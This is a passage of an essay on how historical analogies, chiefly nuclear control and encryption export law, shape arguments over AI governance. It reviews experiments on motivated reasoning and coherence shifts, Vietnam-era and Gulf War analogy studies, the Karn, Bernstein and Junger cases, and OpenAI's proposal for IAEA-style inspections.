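The researchers rely on a statistical model in which Smith's history affects the students' view of his motive, his motive affects the verdict, and the verdict affects everything else, including the analogy. Every link was statistically significant, and the model fitted the data better than three alternatives in which Smith's credibility directly affected several arguments at once. These results support their account, but they had too few students to estimate influence in both directions between the verdict and the arguments, so they assumed a direction for each link.

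The students then judged a second case, about how large a bonus an internet company called Infoscience owed its employees. The contract tied the bonus to what similar local firms paid, and the two sides disagreed over whether the newspaper or the telephone company was more like Infoscience. Holyoak and Simon varied which side gained from which comparison, so that a dislike of companies would not skew the results.

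Among students who had ruled for Quest, 72 percent sided with whoever cited the newspaper, compared with 44 percent of those who had ruled for Smith. This gap wasn't statistically significant either. Students' ratings of the analogies did correlate between the two cases, at .45. That may only mean that people don't change their minds about what the internet resembles within an hour of deciding. Even so, it suggests how a precedent adopted in one dispute could end up in another. Someone who settled on the nuclear comparison when arguing about open weights might use it again when debating liability for accidents, where different features matter.

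Holyoak and Simon also tested whether students could remember their original opinions. In Experiment 2, 19 students rated the arguments, judged the case a week later, and tried to recall their original ratings a week after that. Smith's supporters remembered favouring him much more than they had (an average of −1.32, when the true average was −0.30), while Quest's supporters, on average, recalled their ratings almost exactly. With so few students, this is only weak evidence. In Experiment 3, 63 students completed all the steps in a single session, and both groups remembered their earlier views as closer to their verdict than they had been, a statistically significant result.

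This is a reason to be careful with advocates' accounts of how they came to their views. Someone who says the encryption precedent seemed right from the beginning may be sincere but wrong, so what they wrote at the time is better evidence.

### Coherence without a wish

The students gained nothing from either verdict, and nobody would hold them to their ruling. If their ratings drifted anyway, then people can end up with a one-sided list of arguments without wanting a particular conclusion, and the process of deciding may be enough to produce one.

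Motivated selection requires a conclusion that the person wants, but a coherence shift can produce the same list of points of comparison without one. A programmer who likes open software might reluctantly conclude that a certain AI model is too dangerous to publish. A coherence shift would then make the nuclear comparison look better to her on several dimensions at once, against her wishes, whereas motivated reasoning would lead her to resist it for as long as the evidence allowed.

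The experiments don't separate the two completely. Support for regulating the internet is a policy preference, if a mild one, and students who read about the bad Smith may have wanted him to lose. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) include motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and hindsight bias among the biases that a network of this kind can produce. In their account the process is usually adaptive, but incorrect or overweighted elements can take it over. A strong wish or a vivid image of a mushroom cloud could have this effect. Kunda, however, warns against assuming that the motive to be accurate and the motive to reach a particular conclusion work through the same kinds of mechanism.

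Holyoak and Simon also cite evidence from a real dispute. Barbara Spellman and colleagues followed people's opinions during the Gulf War of 1991. People who came to think worse of Saddam Hussein also tended to become less sympathetic to pacifism, although an opinion of one dictator doesn't settle whether war is ever right. The study was observational, so events in the war could have changed both attitudes separately.

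### People who want one side to win

An experiment on whether a preferred verdict affects how people judge an analogy needs participants who care about the outcome. Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, used discrimination law, on which many people have firm views. They ran one experiment with undergraduates and another with undergraduates and law students. Participants in both read an invented newspaper article that described a discrimination dispute and an earlier case cited as a precedent.

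Participants were more likely to find the earlier case analogous when its outcome supported the policy they favoured in the new one. This finding is closer to the question about AI than anything in the Quest experiments, because who won the earlier case has no bearing on how closely its facts resemble those of the new one. If a person's judgment of the resemblance depends on who won, their preferred verdict is affecting the comparison.

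Braman and Nelson expected the bias to be strongest when the two cases were moderately similar on objective dimensions, and both experiments gave some support for this. The pattern fits Kunda's point that people's wishes affect their judgment most when the evidence allows more than one conclusion. Nuclear technology and encryption are probably both moderately similar to AI.

The participants could see that calling a precedent analogous helps the side it favours. Some may have given the answer that suited their politics without seeing more resemblance, which would be strategic selection. Students answering a questionnaire have little reason to do this, but the ratings alone can't rule it out.

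A related experiment makes the strategic explanation less likely, at least for legal judgments in general. In *Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?* (2007), law students decided whether an invented law was constitutional. The experimenters varied what the law would do but kept the legal evidence the same. Liberal students were more likely to strike down a law that cut taxes than one that raised them, even though they had an incentive to choose the ruling that the evidence best supported. Knowingly giving the weaker answer would have gone against that incentive. However, the students were judging constitutionality, not choosing between precedents.

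People's wishes can also affect what they take the facts to be. On his blog, Cultural Cognition, the legal scholar Dan Kahan describes an experiment in which 200 Americans watched a video of a protest and judged whether the police had been right to break it up. Half believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and half believed they were students at a military recruitment centre opposing the ban on openly gay soldiers. People with the same cultural outlook disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians or shouted in their faces, depending on which protest they thought they were watching. The way people describe a feature can therefore depend on whose side it helps. Advocates who call the spread of AI models either "irreversible" or "inevitable" may be doing something similar, although they are making a judgment about the future rather than describing events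 they have watched.

### Judges, lawyers and trained perception

Expertise might make professional advocates less prone to this bias than undergraduates. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, gave problems about the meaning of a statute to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They changed politically charged details of the problems and tested whether people's answers followed their cultural values.

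In one problem that Kahan and colleagues posed, an officer had alerted a family-counselling centre, and participants had to say whether this broke the law. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52 percent of egalitarian individualists (people who favour equality and personal freedom) and 53 percent of hierarchical communitarians (who favour traditional authority and the interests of the group) found a violation. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups diverged, and 60 percent of the egalitarian individualists found a violation. This was one of the milder divisions the study found among the public.

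The judges' and lawyers' answers did not follow their cultural values. The judges were as divided as the public on questions such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, but the division disappeared when they interpreted statutes. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgment, formed by legal training and experience, protects people from this bias, but only in decisions that involve legal reasoning.

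Braman and Nelson's finding that legal training did not appear to reduce the bias is compatible with these results. Their trained participants were law students, whom Kahan and colleagues also found to be only modestly less biased than the public. The protection, if real, appears only among people who have practised. Practice may not be the cause, since nobody assigned people at random to become judges, and those who do may already have been more careful readers. The statute problems also didn't ask anyone to choose between rival precedents, so the judges might have done worse on Braman and Nelson's task.

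Some legal scholars go further and argue that trained people know more and so can see resemblances that others miss. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail, and the House of Lords held that the manufacturer could owe her a duty of care. Most people would see no likeness between this bottle and a car with a faulty wheel, but a lawyer who knows the field sees at once that the buyer couldn't have discovered the defect in either. The lawyer may find the two cases alike without consciously thinking of that principle.

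On this view, a quick, confident judgment of similarity can come from knowledge. A nuclear inspector who hears that training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips may immediately think of centrifuges. A cryptographer who hears that anyone can copy the weights may think just as quickly of the encryption software that crossed borders despite export controls. Each would then list features one-sidedly, even without favoring a particular policy, because each knows one precedent well and the other poorly.

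Braman and Nelson's method can distinguish this kind of perception from a motivated one. The lawyer should see the likeness between the bottle and the car whether the injured person won or lost the earlier case. If the lawyer sees less likeness when the earlier decision is inconvenient, knowledge isn't the whole explanation.

Experts on AI policy may not have the protection that Kahan and colleagues report for judges. Judges interpreting a statute share methods that they learned in training and use every week. Braman argues in *Law, Politics, and Perception* that judges' preferences affect their decisions, but that their belief in following accepted rules of legal analysis significantly limits the effect. People who compare AI with earlier technologies have no similar rules to follow. They are also usually experts in only part of the comparison. A machine-learning researcher may know how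 much computing a model needs but very little about why nuclear inspections worked. The judges' example suggests that skill in one kind of question gives little protection in another.

### From students to professional advocates

Experiments on students with invented cases can show that a process exists, but not how common it is among professional policy writers. Holyoak and Simon designed the Quest case to be as ambiguous as possible, with six arguments on each side in matching pairs. A case that strongly favoured Smith would have left less room for opinions to shift, so the results apply best to AI if its real features are also fairly evenly divided.

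The instructions also required the students to decide for one party, even if they saw strengths and weaknesses in both positions. An advocate for AI policy, by contrast, can recommend inspections for the largest training runs and free publication for small models, using a different precedent for each. But simple verdicts often do better in campaigns, votes and newspaper columns, so the pressure on the students was partly realistic.

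Professionals differ from students in ways that could strengthen or weaken the bias. They know more facts, which makes an awkward one harder to ignore but also gives them more material for a justification. Their critics will point out features they leave out. But they also have employers, funders and reputations to consider, and an advocate who has defended one precedent in public for five years has far more to lose by giving it up than a student who first read about both half an hour ago. None of these experiments measured the net effect of these differences.

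The experiments also don't show how advocates decide which points of comparison to leave out. Everyone who judged the Quest case read both analogies and matching arguments from the two sides, so Holyoak and Simon could observe only changes in the weight people gave each argument. They acknowledge a similar limit in their simulation, which evaluates a ready-made set of arguments and does not model how a person builds the set. Advocates usually choose their own arguments, and readers may never learn which features they considered and dropped.

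An experiment on AI could borrow Braman and Nelson's design. Safety advocates and open-weights advocates would read the same description of an unfamiliar technology and how governments controlled it, except that half of each camp would read that the controls had worked and half that they had failed. Everyone would then rate how closely the technology resembles AI. Both versions would describe the same features, so the ratings should be the same too. If safety advocates saw a closer likeness when the controls had worked, and open-weights advocates when they had failed, the preferred verdict would be affecting the comparison in both camps. The experimenters would also have to ask about particular features, because a reader could reasonably infer from failed controls that the technology was easy to copy.

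## Studies of earlier disputes, from Vietnam to encryption

Archives and court records show how professionals argued from precedent when a war or a lawsuit was at stake. Foreign policy scholars have used such records to ask whether leaders reason from historical analogies or decide first and look for an analogy afterwards. Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how the United States came to fight in Vietnam, makes the best-known case that leaders do reason from analogies.

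An early example in the book is a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, where President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed sending 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against it, and three colleagues attacked his arguments. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, then asked the others whether they couldn't see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich", where Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938.

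Khong writes arguments of this kind as AX:BX::AY:BY. In Lodge's argument, event A (Munich) and event B (Vietnam) share a feature X, Western indolence. A led to Y, a world war, so Lodge concluded that B would too. The inference rests on that one shared feature. Lodge left out many differences, including that Germany in 1938 was a great industrial power and North Vietnam was a poor farming country.

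### Did analogies shape the decision in 1965?

Khong interviewed surviving officials, including Ball, and read newly declassified documents. He counted the analogies that officials used for Vietnam between 1950 and 1966, with separate tallies for public statements and private discussions. He concentrates on three: Munich, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, the battle in 1954 at which Vietnamese forces defeated the French army. In his account, policymakers use an analogy for six tasks:

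1. to define what kind of situation they face
2. to judge what is at stake
3. to suggest what to do
4. to predict whether an option will succeed
5. to judge whether it is morally right
6. to warn of its dangers

The comparison with Korea suggested an answer to each question. It made Vietnam look like an invasion of the South by the North, with high stakes for the whole Cold War. It favoured sending troops, which had saved South Korea and seemed just. It also suggested a risk that China would intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces advanced towards its border. The comparison with Dien Bien Phu instead made the war look like a Western army's losing fight against a nationalist movement.

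Khong then compares these answers with the options Johnson had, which ranged from withdrawal to calling up the reserves and bombing the North much more heavily. Johnson chose a middle course of a large ground force and limited bombing. That choice closely fits the lessons of Korea, which were to intervene but to avoid anything that might bring in China.

Khong relies mainly on the same point to answer the charge that the analogies were only justifications. If officials had wanted only an excuse for fighting, almost any story about aggression would have done, and such a story would not explain why they chose this form of war over a harsher one. They also used the analogies in secret meetings, where they had no voters to persuade. Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think, and not only to justify themselves.

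His point about the form of the war is stronger than his point about secrecy. People also try to persuade one another in private, and Lodge was trying to win an argument against Ball. Johnson may also have decided before the two men argued. On 17 July, four days earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance had cabled Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that Johnson intended to go ahead with the larger troop plan. Lodge's remark is therefore poor evidence that the Munich analogy changed anyone's mind that week, though it could have influenced the same people for years beforehand.

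The chosen option may also have fit Korea simply because Chinese intervention was a real danger in 1965, which an official could have feared because of current intelligence without thinking about 1950. The interviews can't settle this, because Khong spoke to Ball in 1986, two decades after the events, and the students in Holyoak and Simon's experiments misremembered their earlier opinions within weeks.

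Two memos from the time show the choice of comparison points more directly. In October 1964 Ball listed how South Vietnam differed from South Korea. In Korea, unlike in Vietnam, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government whose people were ready to fight, against an army that had openly crossed a border. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued in a memo that the French defeat was not a useful analogy, because France had been a colonial power with a weak government and a public tired of the war.

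Both lists were largely accurate, but they supported opposite conclusions. Ball looked for differences between Vietnam and Korea, the precedent that supported intervention, while Bundy looked for differences between Vietnam and France's war, the precedent that counted against it. Tversky's experiment on the two Germanys suggests that differences between well-known cases are easy to find. But someone who sincerely believed that Vietnam would end like France's war would also have thought Korea was the comparison that most needed correcting.

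### The Gulf War vote

Congress, a larger sample than Johnson's circle, debated in January 1991 whether to authorise a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* describes the public argument as largely about whether the Second World War or Vietnam was the more relevant precedent. Supporters of war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents feared another long and pointless war.

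In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) tested whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected what members of Congress decided. They concluded that analogies were "not independent variables in the policy process" and that members mostly used them to justify choices that ideology and party had already determined.

The vote itself suggests that party was important. The House authorised force by 250 votes to 183, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Three Republicans and about two thirds of Democrats voted against. Party alone would have predicted a member's vote correctly about four times in five. Ideology helps explain many of the other votes, because many of the 86 Democrats who voted for war were southern conservatives.

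However, the finding may understate Vietnam's influence, because ideology is partly made of lessons people have already drawn from history. A Democrat who turned against foreign wars because of Vietnam would count as a liberal by 1991, and a statistical comparison would then attribute to liberalism an influence that began with Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke's result is therefore good evidence that citing Vietnam in the debate of January 1991 did little to decide votes, but weaker evidence that the memory of the war had little effect on them.

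It also conflicts with Khong's result less than it seems to. Members of Congress had to vote yes or no in public, and party predicts such votes well. Johnson had a range of options, and Khong's best evidence concerns which one he picked. If both studies are right, an analogy has less effect on whether people want to act than on how they act once they have decided to. In AI policy, the nuclear precedent might then convert few opponents of regulation but make its supporters much more likely to think of inspectors and an international agency.

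Neither study covers ordinary voters in much detail. In December 2025, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2025) still described it as unclear whether, how and why analogies affect public opinion.

### Births and divorces in Quebec

In October 1995 the Canadian province of Quebec voted on whether to become independent, and the No side won by about one percentage point. For *Constraints Underlying Analogy use in a Real-World Context*, Blanchette and Dunbar (1997) collected every article about the referendum that Montreal's three main newspapers printed in one week of the campaign. They counted a passage as an analogy only if someone said that two things were alike and applied at least one feature of one to the other.

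Of the 434 articles, 167 (38 percent) contained analogies, with 234 different ones in all. About three quarters compared the referendum with something outside politics, most often religion and magic, sports or family relationships. The Yes and No sides drew on the same categories in similar proportions but never used the same source within a category. Among the family analogies, for example, forming a new country could be like the birth of a baby or like a divorce.

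Comparing secession to a birth emphasises that a new country comes into existence, while comparing it to a divorce emphasises that an existing union breaks up, and both are true. Blanchette and Dunbar suggest that campaigners choose the sources of their analogies partly for the emotions they evoke. Where their two coders agreed on a source's emotional tone, they judged about 45 percent positive, 40 percent negative and 15 percent neutral. This could explain why opponents answered an analogy with another from the same category instead of disputing its features. Lessig likewise answered the open-source precedent with an analogy to nuclear weapons.

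*Analogy use in naturalistic settings* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2001), a later analysis of the same 234 analogies, reports that speakers' goals influenced which sources they selected, as one would expect if selection were motivated or strategic. But these were the last days of a close campaign, when people speak to win and newspapers print the most quotable lines, so the count shows what campaigners thought would persuade readers. They may have used different analogies in private. For example, a separatist who publicly compared independence to a birth may have worried privately that it would be more like a divorce.

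### One program, two descriptions

In the American disputes over exporting encryption, the government stressed the function of source code, while the people who challenged the export rules stressed the ideas it expresses. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other programmers can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a computer can run. Source code for encryption therefore explains a method and is also most of a working tool.

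In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code for several methods of encryption. The department replied that he could do so without a licence. A week later he asked about a diskette with the same source code on it. The department classed the diskette, unlike the book, as a "defense article", on the same list as tanks and military radar.

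Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. He had argued at length that the code on the diskette was speech, since people can read source code and the diskette contained comments useful only to a human. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) was willing to assume that it was speech, but held that the constitutional test depended on the government's reason for the rule. The government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages, whatever ideas the code might express. A rule with that kind of reason faces a milder test, and Richey decided that the export limits passed it.

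The book and the diskette differed in how much effort it took to use the code. Anyone could type or scan the printed code into a computer, but Karn conceded that this took more time and trouble than using the diskette. In its *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the U.S. Department of State emphasized another concession, that the code on the diskette was only a few steps away from an operating program. The EFF had also read the department's decision as an objection to code that was ready to use.

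The importance of a few hours of typing depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. The work may deter a casual user, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and turned them back into working software. The pages had left the United States legally as books. Karn had made a similar objection, that the code was already available abroad. Richey replied that the president had judged the spread of encryption harmful and that courts should not second-guess him on foreign policy.

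No higher court ruled on this reasoning. While Karn's appeal was pending, the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to be argued under those rules.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In June 1992 he submitted the source code and some explanatory papers to the State Department, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department at first claimed control over both. By the appeal, the government had given up its claim to the papers but not to the software, according to an unofficial hearing transcript published by the EFF. This was much the same as its position in Karn's case, where the explanation was free but the program was restricted.

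In April 1996, less than a month after Richey ruled against Karn, the district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, took the opposite view and held that source code is speech. Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, then found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning they required speakers to get official permission before publishing. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints. In 1997 Patel reached the same result under the Commerce Department's rules, which treated encryption software differently from other software.

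The government appealed and lost again in May 1999, by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher held that encryption source code is expression when cryptographers use it in their field. *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes her reasoning that cryptographers express scientific ideas in code as mathematicians do in equations and economists in graphs. She limited the ruling to source code and did not claim that all software is speech. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought the main purpose of encryption source code is to control a computer, so he saw the rules as limits on a device.

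The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the appeals court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The rehearing never produced a decision on the merits, because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the case went back to the district court. A judge dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. People who cite this case as having established that code is speech are therefore relying on an appeal opinion with no force as precedent. (Patel's district court rulings remain on the books, but they don't bind other judges.)

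Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export the same software in electronic form. In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled for the government. He accepted that source code can sometimes express ideas, but he thought it was inherently functional and that people export it mainly to encrypt things. Venable (1998), the law firm representing Karn, had to tell the court in Karn's case that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Patel.

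Junger's appeal ended differently from Bernstein's. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court added that the government may still regulate code because of what it does, if it can show that the harm is real and the rule is suited to preventing it. It did not strike down the export rules, and sent the case back because they had just changed. This opinion was never withdrawn, so it is a better authority than Bernstein for the claim that code is speech, though a less convenient one for anybody who wants that claim to end the argument. (Some advocates now say the same of model weights.)

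The judges in these cases largely agreed that people read source code and that computers run it after a further step. Their results depended on which of these facts they treated as decisive, and that depended a good deal on the legal question they asked. Richey asked why the government wanted the rule, which led him to focus on the code's function, while Fletcher asked what cryptographers do with source code, which led her to focus on expression. The Sixth Circuit used expression to decide whether the First Amendment applied and function to decide how much regulation to allow. Advocates who compare AI with earlier technologies could likewise say which decision each feature is supposed to settle.

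### Four metaphors for encryption

Before any of these rulings, the legal scholar A. Michael Froomkin had predicted that judges would deal with encryption by comparing it to something familiar. Froomkin (1995), in *The Metaphor Is the Key*, was writing about key escrow and not about exports. The Clipper Chip was voluntary, but he considered what would happen if Congress required everyone who used strong encryption to register their keys with the government. He thought four metaphors were likely to appeal to the courts, and each one picks out a different feature of an encrypted message:

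| Metaphor | Feature it emphasises | Consequence for compulsory key escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Car | The message travels over a shared network | Police could make brief checks without a warrant, as at a roadside checkpoint |
| Language | The message has meaning for those who know the cipher | The government could not ban a cipher or demand a translation |
| Safe | A key keeps other people out | Courts can order a suspect to hand over a physical key, but the law on memorised combinations is unsettled |
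| House | The sender encrypts the message before it leaves home | Constitutional protection would be close to its strongest |

The car metaphor shows that a small comparison can have large legal consequences. Each message from a Clipper device carried a short field that identified the chip. Police could check this field to see whether the device was registered, without reading the message. If the message is a car on the information highway, the check is like looking at a licence plate. The Supreme Court had already allowed police to stop every driver at sobriety checkpoints, although only about 1.5 percent of those stopped had been drinking. Froomkin warned that if the car metaphor prevailed, people would have far fewer constitutional rights online than under any of the other metaphors.

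The car and language metaphors both describe communication, but they lead to opposite results. The safe metaphor can also support either side. A safe normally stays in one place and a message moves, so a judge might decide to treat a safe in transit as luggage. Courts let police detain luggage briefly for a dog to sniff, and checking the field on a Clipper message is somewhat like that sniff.

Froomkin also examined objections to his metaphors. Dorothy Denning, a cryptologist, had argued that encrypted text isn't language, because it has no meaningful words or phrases and nobody can produce or understand it without a machine. Froomkin accepted most of these differences but concluded that they mostly don't matter to the First Amendment, because it protects wordless expression such as photographs and silent protest, and would protect someone who speaks through a voice synthesizer. This is a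 good way to test a point of comparison, because he judged relevance by the purpose of the law and not by the answer he wanted.

Elsewhere he reasoned in the other direction, openly choosing a metaphor for its results. He suggested that it might be time to stop calling the internet a highway because of how the car metaphor would affect civil liberties, and he defended the language metaphor partly because rejecting it might have undesirable consequences. Lawyers regard the consequences of a ruling as a legitimate reason for or against it, so this isn't necessarily a fault in a law review article, but it would be a circular way to find out what encryption resembles.

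His article predicts how courts might rule, but Congress never made key escrow compulsory, so no judge had to choose among the four metaphors. The history of wiretapping gives his prediction some support. In 1928 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the wires ran outside the suspect's home. In 1967 it held that recording a call from a public telephone booth was a search, because the Constitution protects people, not places. The Court's focus had moved from where the call was intercepted to what privacy the caller could reasonably expect, and the result changed with it. But nearly forty years had passed and the telephone had become part of everyday life, which may have changed the justices' view of privacy before it changed their description of a phone call.

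Froomkin expected fear to matter at least as much as metaphors, with fear of an all-seeing state on one side and fear of drug traffickers and terrorists on the other. He thought that the more closely a test case resembled the public's idea of a terrorist plot, the less likely a court would be to strike down compulsory escrow.

### Party, timing and private papers

Records of this kind can show whether the use of a precedent follows party lines. It plainly did in Congress in 1991, when members found convincing the analogy that supported their party's position. The encryption rulings are not so clearly divided by party. President Carter had appointed Patel and Fletcher, who treated code as expression, and President Nixon had appointed Richey, who ruled for the government. But Gwin, a recent appointee of President Clinton, also ruled for the government. These judges are too few to establish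 a pattern either way.

Dates are often more informative. An analogy that first appears in the files after a decision can't have caused it, which is why Vance's cable matters so much to how we interpret Lodge's outburst. Khong's count by quarter, from 1961 to 1966, helps date the analogies. But even one that appears years before a decision only could have influenced it, because the person using it may have wanted the policy for just as long.

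Studying several crises can also show when people avoid a precedent they usually favour. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* observes that American leaders avoided mentioning Munich when they saw a greater risk of war with the Soviet Union or China, as Eisenhower did in 1956 during the Hungarian uprising and the Suez crisis. It asks whether presidents cited Munich only when it helped justify interventions they already wanted. The suspicion is fair, but a president who thought nuclear war the greatest danger could honestly have considered Munich a bad guide to Hungary, since Hitler had no nuclear weapons.

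Officials who cite a precedent in every speech but never in a memo probably chose it for the audience. It is less safe to infer that they believe a precedent because they cite it in private, since a private letter may also be written to persuade its reader. In April 1954 Eisenhower wrote to Winston Churchill, then the British prime minister, to ask for joint action in Indochina while the French were under siege at Dien Bien Phu. He reminded Churchill that their countries had failed to stop Hitler, Mussolini and Japan by not acting together in time. Eisenhower may have believed the comparison, but he would also have known that it would appeal to Churchill, who had made his name by opposing the Munich agreement.

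Courts can compel documents and sworn testimony, which historians can't, but even courts seldom establish a motive. In Karn's case, the government said it restricted the diskette to protect its ability to read foreign messages. Karn questioned the logic of that reason but offered no evidence that it was a pretext, and Richey accepted it as stated.

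## What safety advocates stress when they invoke nuclear control

On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed in the company's post *Governance of superintelligence* that something like the IAEA should inspect the most powerful AI projects. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The founders give their reasons openly in the post, so readers can see which features they compared.

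### OpenAI's proposal

The post is about superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than systems that match people at most tasks. The founders put most weight on the size of the possible harm. Since superintelligence might threaten humanity's survival, they write, "we can't just be reactive", and they cite nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies of this kind. They also stress compute and energy use as a chokepoint, and tracking these gives them "some hope" that inspections could work in practice. They therefore propose an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for any project above some threshold of capability or compute.

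The founders also limited the comparison. They argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and they thought the systems of 2023 carried about as much risk as other internet technologies. They therefore used both rival precedents, comparing current systems to the internet and more capable future ones to nuclear technology.

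They don't discuss how well the IAEA has worked or what would happen to a country that refused to admit inspectors. They also don't discuss what would happen if someone stole or published a finished model, although the authority they propose could set security levels.

Towards the end of the post, the founders justify building superintelligence partly by arguing that stopping it would be very difficult. They say the cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders is growing quickly, and even a global surveillance regime might not succeed. But falling costs and more builders would also make inspections harder, because more projects would reach any given level of capability with fewer chips. Oddly, the founders don't take this into account when they consider whether inspections would work. They could reply that inspecting a few very large projects is easier than preventing every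 project, which may be true for some years, but they don't make that argument in the post.

### From catastrophe and a chokepoint to inspections

Written out in full, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
2. Fines and lawsuits come after the damage, so governments must act before anyone completes or releases a dangerous system.
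3. To act in time, they must know who is building one.
4. Building one takes a large amount of a scarce physical input.
5. Whoever tracks that input can find the builders, inspect them and cut off those who break the rules.
6. A country that restrains only its own companies may fall behind its rivals, so the inspections should be international.

The case for inspections depends on both the danger, which gives governments a reason to act early, and the chokepoint in advanced chips, which gives them a way to do it. Scarce chips would be no reason to inspect harmless AI, and inspectors wouldn't know where to look if anyone could build dangerous AI with ordinary equipment. A writer who stresses other similarities needs other arguments to reach the same policy. Chakravorti (2026), for example, argued in Foreign Policy for comparing AI with nuclear weapons because of systemic risk, the need for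 coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Those similarities could justify many kinds of coordination, with or without inspectors.

Copying breaks step 5. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, so control of plutonium limits the number of bombs as well as the number of countries that can make them. Control of chips limits only who can train a leading model, and officials who track chips will not find someone who downloads the weights. (Running thousands of copies at once still takes a lot of hardware, so compute keeps some value as a means of control.)

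Advocates can repair the argument by adding that finished models must stay with developers whom the inspectors can reach. Developers would then have to guard their weights and not publish the most dangerous ones. People who start from the nuclear precedent therefore have a reason to oppose open weights even if they have no other objection to open software.

Girish Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. An appendix compares compute with uranium, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that they name two limits of the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and trained weights could spread once released, a risk that has no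 direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Sastry and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of controlling an input without claiming that nuclear rules would transfer.

Sceptics disagree about the physical part of the comparison. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) finds AI and nuclear weapons more different than alike but grants that both depend on finite physical inputs. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the physical comparison in their AI Frontiers essay against the nuclear framework. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can get only from them. They argue that AI has no such input because smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

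Horowitz and Kahn say exactly why they think nuclear control worked, so readers can check their reasoning. Their evidence supports the claim that the chokepoint for AI is less secure than the nuclear one and may not last, but it doesn't rule out similar control of AI. They report that one Taiwanese company dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier. The nuclear cartel was also imperfect, since Pakistan and North Korea both got the bomb. How much the weakness of the AI chokepoint matters depends on how much time governments need.

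### One precedent, several policies

In the same month as OpenAI's post, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". They compared AI with nuclear war only in the scale of harm and the attention it deserves, and didn't mention a chokepoint or ask for inspectors. The statement doesn't favour any particular policy, and governments deal with pandemics and nuclear war in very different ways.

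*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford University centre for international security, calls it misleadingly simple to compare harm from AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It warns that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. The paper's title proposes nuclear winter, a slow cooling of the climate after a nuclear war, as a closer match. This matters for step 2 of the argument for inspections, because if harm from AI builds up gradually, governments may have time to respond to the first signs, unless the early damage is irreversible.

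Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper draws on a different part of nuclear history, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that the other could destroy it in reply to an attack. It proposes a counterpart called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In Hatz's summary, states would hold back from a bid for dominance through superintelligence because rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. The rest of the strategy would make the United States more competitive and keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, partly by securing chips and model weights. The strategy thus takes into account that AI can be copied, but it focuses mainly on rivalry between states, and this kind of deterrence needs no international inspectorate.

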